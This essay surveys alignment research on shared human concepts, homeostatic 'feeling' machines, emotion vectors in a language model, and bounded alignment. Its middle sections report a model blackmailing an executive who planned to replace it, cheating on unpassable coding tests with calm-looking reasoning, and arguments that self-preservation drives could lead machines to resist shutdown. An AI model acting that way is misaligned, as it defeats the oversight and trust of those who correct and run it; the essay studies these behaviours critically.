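A babysitter told to "keep the children away from the stove" will keep them away from a hot iron too, because she knows what the rule is for. An AI system that already has roughly the human concept of harm should likewise need little instruction. It should also be easier to check, since people can guess how it will treat cases they haven't tested.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason why a system might come to share human concepts even without copying them. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that very little about a thing matters at a distance. A full bucket holds some 10²⁶ molecules, but someone across the yard needs only a few facts about it, such as its weight, its temperature and how close the water is to the rim. Wentworth hypothesizes that most of the world can be summarized this briefly, that these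 summaries are roughly the concepts people use, and that a wide range of other minds would arrive at the same ones. If he is right, developers might be able to find a human concept inside a model and point to it instead of defining it.

The hypothesis is more convincing for physical concepts such as weight than for social ones such as consent. The weight of water matters to anything that lifts it, but an operation leaves the same scar whether or not the patient agreed to it. Consent affects what happens afterward because people treat the surgeon differently. Learning the concept therefore helps a system predict people, but it might not help a system that learned only from physical results.

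Evidence that different systems converge is also mixed. The models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested had partly converged in their associations with abstract words, but not on the human pattern. These models also learned from much the same text, which would make them similar whether or not their concepts are natural in Wentworth's sense.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether human-like concepts help a system learn values. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and had people score how moral each action was and rate how similar pairs of actions were. They also obtained similarities from 20 language models and gave each model's similarities to a simple learning program as a fixed input. The program repeatedly chose one of ten actions, received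 its human morality score as a reward, and used the similarities to estimate the scores of similar actions. After 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, it had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

The more closely a map matched the human one, the better the program's choices were and the fewer immoral actions it took along the way. In the simplest case that Wynn and colleagues analyze, the program's guess about a new action is

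c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + k)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the scores of two actions the system has tried, k is the similarity between them, and c is the similarity of each to a new action. Suppose a household robot has learned that stealing candy and taking coins from a tip jar both score −3, on a scale from −3 to 3, and that k is 0.5, and it then finds a lost wallet. If its map puts c at 0.6, it predicts −2.4 for keeping the cash and leaves the cash alone. If its map puts c at 0.1, it predicts −0.4 and may have to take the cash to learn that people object.

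The pattern held for nine of the ten values that Wynn and colleagues tested, including honesty and fairness. The exception was the difficulty of an action, for which a human-like map gave no reliable benefit on new actions. A human-like map was also not the best choice when the reward was just the length of the description.

A weakness of the comparison is that a model whose similarities resemble people's may simply understand language better. Wynn and colleagues avoided this problem in more than 2,300 simulations by starting with a perfect map and corrupting it by varying amounts. But they built the perfect map from the moral scores, so it already contained much of the answer. The simulations still showed that a sufficiently bad map is worse than no map.

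A model can learn from few examples even if its representations are unlike people's. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 image-recognition models with more than 425,000 human judgments of similarity. They had the models learn new categories from 1 to 80 pictures each. The models most like people did best, but those least like people did better than those in between.

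Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this from a simple model of teaching. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as whether it is more like a cat or a truck, and a student misreads each answer with probability ε. Each answer then gives the student

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of information. This is about 0.53 bits when ε is 0.1 and zero when it is 0.5. It is 0.53 again when ε is 0.9, because a student who knows that nine answers in ten come out backward can reverse them all. It isn't clear that the least human-like image models really do reverse human judgments. They may just sort pictures in some other way that works. A system like that would be awkward for alignment, since it could learn from a handful of examples while people had little idea how it would extend them.

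### Prejudice and new cases

Sucholutsky and Griffiths illustrate mismatched concepts with a sixteenth-century alchemist who watches a modern chemist's experiment and learns little from it. The example also shows the risk of trying to make a model's concepts match human ones. A model whose concepts matched the alchemist's perfectly would learn quickly from him and be easy for him to check, but it would share his mistakes about chemistry.

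Moral concepts carry the same risk. Until 1991, English law generally treated a wife as having consented to sex with her husband by marrying him. A model that had learned "consent" from the law books of 1913 would have learned that exception too, and most lawyers of the time would have found nothing wrong with its answers.

Averaging human judgments does not remove such errors, and it hides disagreement. Wynn and colleagues' scores came from English-speaking internet users in the United States. The researchers suspect that difficulty was an exception because people vary so much in what they find difficult. But people also differ over what is fair or honest, and this is harder to see when a study reports the average of 20 raters.

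Human concepts also don't clearly apply to situations nobody has described. Suppose a woman lets an AI assistant arrange her mother's care, and the assistant agrees with the care home's assistant to share her mother's medical records. A model that reasons by similarity has to decide whether this is more like acting under a power of attorney or ticking a box under terms that nobody reads. That similarity is c in the formula above, and people disagree about it, so the model has no settled human judgment to match.

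These objections apply to any method that relies on people to teach values. They are a good reason to keep inherited concepts open to revision, but they do little to support preferring a system that starts without those concepts.

### Machines with something to lose

A system could have the human concept of harm and still be indifferent to causing it. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that an intelligent machine should have its own goal of keeping itself going. Living things do this through homeostasis, the regulation of the body within limits that allow survival. In their account, feelings express how that regulation is going and help guide behavior. They propose a new class of machines with vulnerable bodies, perhaps made of soft materials, which might acquire something similar and, with it, a way to care about what they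 do.

An agent that cares about itself needs something more to care about others, and Yoshida and Man (2025) looked for what that is in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. Their simplest experiment is modeled on studies in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Two simulated agents each have high or low energy. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. Only one agent, the Possessor, can act, and at each step it either eats or passes food to the other, the Partner. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

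The Possessor learns by trial and error. Its reward is any fall in its "drive", which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when its energy is low. Yoshida and Man compared four versions.

| Version | Sees the Partner's energy | Adds half the Partner's drive to its own | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | To keep the food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | To keep the food |
| Affective | No | Yes | To pass food often, needed or not |
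| Full | Yes | Yes | To pass food mostly when needed |

Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. Passing food lowers the Partner's drive by 2.94, and in the coupled versions the Possessor receives half of that, 1.47, as a reward. By not eating, the Possessor runs a 10% risk of dropping to low energy itself, which reduces its reward by 0.29 on average. Without the coupling, the Possessor takes this risk and gets no reward for passing food, even if it can see that the Partner is starving.

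The results were similar when the Possessor had to carry food along a row of squares, and when both agents could move around freely and an injured one depended on the other to feed it.

The same calculation shows that the Possessor's own needs contribute nothing to the helping and are its only reason to keep the food. An agent with no needs, rewarded only for the Partner's energy, would have a reason to pass the food on and none to keep it, though Yoshida and Man did not test one. Their experiment is good evidence that knowing about someone's need does not by itself produce help, but it does not show that the helper has to be vulnerable too.

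Having the same kind of body might still help an agent recognize need. In a further experiment, the Possessor saw the Partner's energy only through an "expression" of five numbers that a fixed network produced from it. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expressions, then read the Partner's expressions the same way. With this skill and the coupling, the pair survived for up to about 2,800 steps on the row of squares, compared with about 350 with the skill alone.

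This worked because both agents turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way. A machine that needs electricity and cooling would not show those needs the way a person shows hunger, so it could not learn to read people by studying itself. Kadambi and colleagues suggest that alignment could emerge if people and machines shared a sensitivity to bodily needs, but they would have to find a way around this difference.

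### Desperation without a body

Something that works like an emotion can already change what a model does. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They call the resulting pattern an emotion vector.

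The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although only the number had changed. When the researchers added the "blissful" vector to the model's activity while it read about a task, the task's preference score rose by 212 points on a scale like the one used to rate chess players. On the usual version of that scale, the model would go from choosing the task half the time to choosing it about 77% of the time.

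The effects on conduct were larger. In one test, the model runs a fictional company's email and learns that an executive who is about to replace it is having an affair. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, reports that an early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of trials across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding a small amount of "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. Subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%.

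The same thing happened with programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Going from strongly subtracting "desperate" to strongly adding it raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The model's written reasoning sometimes showed no agitation, so someone checking it for signs of trouble might have missed the cause.

Adding a pleasant emotion or subtracting an unpleasant one did not always improve the model's behavior. Adding "loving" made the model more likely to go along with a user who believed that his paintings predicted disasters, while subtracting it made the model harsher. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, apparently by making the model less hesitant.

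Adding a vector shows what effect the pattern can have, but not how much of the original 22% it caused. Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that their results don't imply that the model feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state in its activity. The vectors mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, including the emotions of characters in a story. This is very different from the continuous self-regulation that Man and Damasio have in mind.

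The emotion vectors came mainly from training on human text. To predict what a desperate character will do next, a model has to learn that desperate people cut corners, and it apparently applies this to its own role too. So the emotion results fit the argument about inherited concepts better than the argument that values require a body. They also suggest remedies that don't require a body. Anthropic proposes monitoring the vectors as an early warning and adding more examples of people coping well under pressure to the training text. It warns that training a model to suppress emotional language might only teach it to hide the underlying pattern.

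### A reason to resist

The model in the blackmail test had no needs, yet it behaved like someone trying to stay alive. A machine with real needs would have a permanent reason to behave that way. If its designers made staying charged and undamaged its basic goal, a technician coming to switch it off would threaten that goal. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, thinks that any generally intelligent agent needs a drive for self-preservation, and that this drive gives rise to others, including the drive to dominate.

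Coupling the machine to people would not remove this risk, because the result depends on how much weight the machine gives their needs. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task, the weight was 0.5. By the one-step calculation above, the Possessor would stop helping if the weight fell below 0.1, because the risk to itself would then exceed its share of the Partner's relief. The designers chose the weight and kept it fixed, but a machine that kept learning for years might end up with a different one.

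It is also unclear whether good conduct requires feeling. The Possessor that could see the Partner starving did nothing, while the one that was coupled but blind helped generously without knowing when its help was needed. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing for her patient and still check the dose twice. Developers can train a system to check the dose and test whether it does, but there is no agreed test for whether a machine cares. For now, this makes it hard to justify giving machines needs for the sake of alignment.

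### Concepts that words may not carry

A model gets its human concepts and human-like emotions from human records, and training it on results could lead it away from both. AlphaZero formed chess concepts that grandmasters had to learn from it, and a model that practices medicine or runs a company could also form concepts that are new to experts. If people could not understand those concepts, they would have trouble judging the model's advice.

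Some signs of this appear in how models write. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero, trained on checkable tasks without worked human examples, mixed languages in its reasoning and was hard to read. Rewarding a later model for keeping to one language made its reasoning more readable but slightly lowered its performance. This is evidence only about wording, and the concepts behind it may not have changed.

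In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied how well one model can pass a concept to another in words. A sending model receives a description, such as "joke ends with surprise", and labels a set of texts yes or no. A receiving model sees only the texts and labels, and writes a description that would produce those labels. The researchers then use each description to label new texts and measure how much information the two sets of labels share. The result is one bit if the sets match perfectly and are half yes and half no, and zero if they are unrelated.

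They tested 1,270 concepts from areas such as humor, peer review and patents, using pairs drawn from 14 models with about 1 to 73 billion weights. A search program improved the descriptions for each pair. For each concept, they then fitted a curve showing how transmission changed as the models became more capable. They measured success against how well the best models passed on simple rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

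| Result | Concepts | More common among these |
|---|---|---|
| Already meets the standard | 321 | Local patterns, such as a setup and punchline |
| Still improving | 884 | Patterns across a whole text, such as a consistent fictional world |
| Levels off below the standard | 65 | Identity and social groups, such as a comic's voice |

None of the 65 concepts met the standard with GPT-5.6, which was far more capable than the 14 models, or when the receiver saw 90 labeled texts instead of 30. Adding examples to the sender's description barely helped. With each of two models, about 40 of 449 concepts improved noticeably, but only four improved with both, about as many as expected by chance. Further training on top of text prediction helped the other two groups more than it helped the 65.

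The concepts that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models. Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 concepts, and people agreed at least moderately on 28 of those 37. For instance, trained annotators mostly agree on whom a dark joke targets. People agreed poorly on many concepts that models passed on well, such as how funny a joke is. Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which people pick up by living in a society. On this view, an in-joke is hard to define for someone who was never in the group.

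The case for a social explanation is weaker than the researchers' summary suggests. Only about 15 of the 65 concepts (23%) fell into the category of identity and social groups, though that was more than in the other two groups of concepts. The grouping of individual concepts is also uncertain, since 163 of the 1,270 had less than a 60% chance of landing in the same group when the researchers resampled the data. Annotators who agree on a joke's target may simply share a background, and they have not put their concept into words for anyone, so the human figures come from a different and perhaps easier task.

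The study tests whether models can pass human concepts to one another, while the worry about training by results is about whether a model can explain its own concepts to a person. The study still matters for the other half of the problem, getting human values into a model. Developers often state those values as written principles or scoring guides. If models cannot convey some social concepts to one another in words, a written principle that relies on those concepts may not work as developers expect.

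In a 2025 position paper, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people and machines need new shared words, because their concepts differ and existing words often fit poorly. Some of these words would name human concepts that people want to teach a machine, and others would name machine concepts that people need to learn. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made its answers more varied.

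Both of those words stand for things people already understood, so the demonstration was about control, not learning an alien concept. People do learn unfamiliar concepts through new words and practice, as medical students do when they learn to hear a heart murmur. The experience of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves is some evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts too. But people can name a concept without knowing whether it is a good one. A bank's staff could name the pattern its model uses to turn down loans, and learn to spot it, before anyone realized that it mostly tracked the applicant's neighborhood.

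### Bounded alignment

Minai thinks people should give up on complete alignment. An agent able to serve people in the real world, even as a waiter, would need to be autonomous, creative and able to keep learning. Those abilities would also let it deceive and disobey. It would sense and act so differently from people that the two would typically have no common set of concepts for agreeing on values, just as people and other animals have none.

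He proposes aiming for bounded alignment instead, by analogy with bounded rationality, the idea that people make do with good-enough decisions. An agent meets this standard if its behavior is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal" to almost everyone it affects. He expects no more of it than of well-behaved people and trained animals. He would make agents more like living things, so that they and people can understand each other, and teach them values in stages from the start. He compares the current method, which adds values after a model has learned from vast amounts of text, to civilizing an adult who was raised by wolves.

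Minai's comparison with people is a useful argument against the idea that a test could certify an agent as safe forever, but it sets too low a standard for software. A person who behaves badly can only be in one place, and other people mostly have different faults, whereas copies of a model share the same ones. If a billion people each made ten requests a day and a model behaved unacceptably in one case per million, it would do so 10,000 times a day, with many of those cases sharing a cause. People and dogs also answer to others who can punish or avoid them, while most AI systems do not.

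Minai's premise that general ability requires self-preservation and other drives is also doubtful. The best models of 2026 carry out long software tasks without needs of their own. Minai defines general intelligence as exploiting an environment on one's own behalf, so he could reply that these models don't have it yet. But that makes his premise true by definition, and developers remain free to build systems that don't fit the definition.

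### Correction or drift

As models learn more from their own experience, training on results can correct errors that all the human records share, but it can also replace a sound human concept with something that merely scores well. From the outside, both changes look like a model disagreeing with people.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on whether patients recover, and the model starts advising against a common treatment. The model may have detected real harm, as a similar model might have done with bloodletting in 1800. Or the hospital's records may count every return visit as a failure, including the checkups that follow this treatment. Doctors could easily understand a model that kept closely to their own concept of harm, but it would be less likely to reveal their mistakes.

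In this example, a trial could settle the matter by counting deaths instead of return visits, but no trial can establish what should count as consent. Training a model on recovery rates adjusts the same network that stores its concept of consent. This could unintentionally erode that concept, which recovery rates don't measure, much as robot training made models forget unrelated subjects.

The hospital could guard against this by asking the model the same questions about consent after each round of training and comparing its answers with people's. This would detect a change, but someone would still have to use people's existing concept of consent to decide whether the new answer was a mistake or an improvement.
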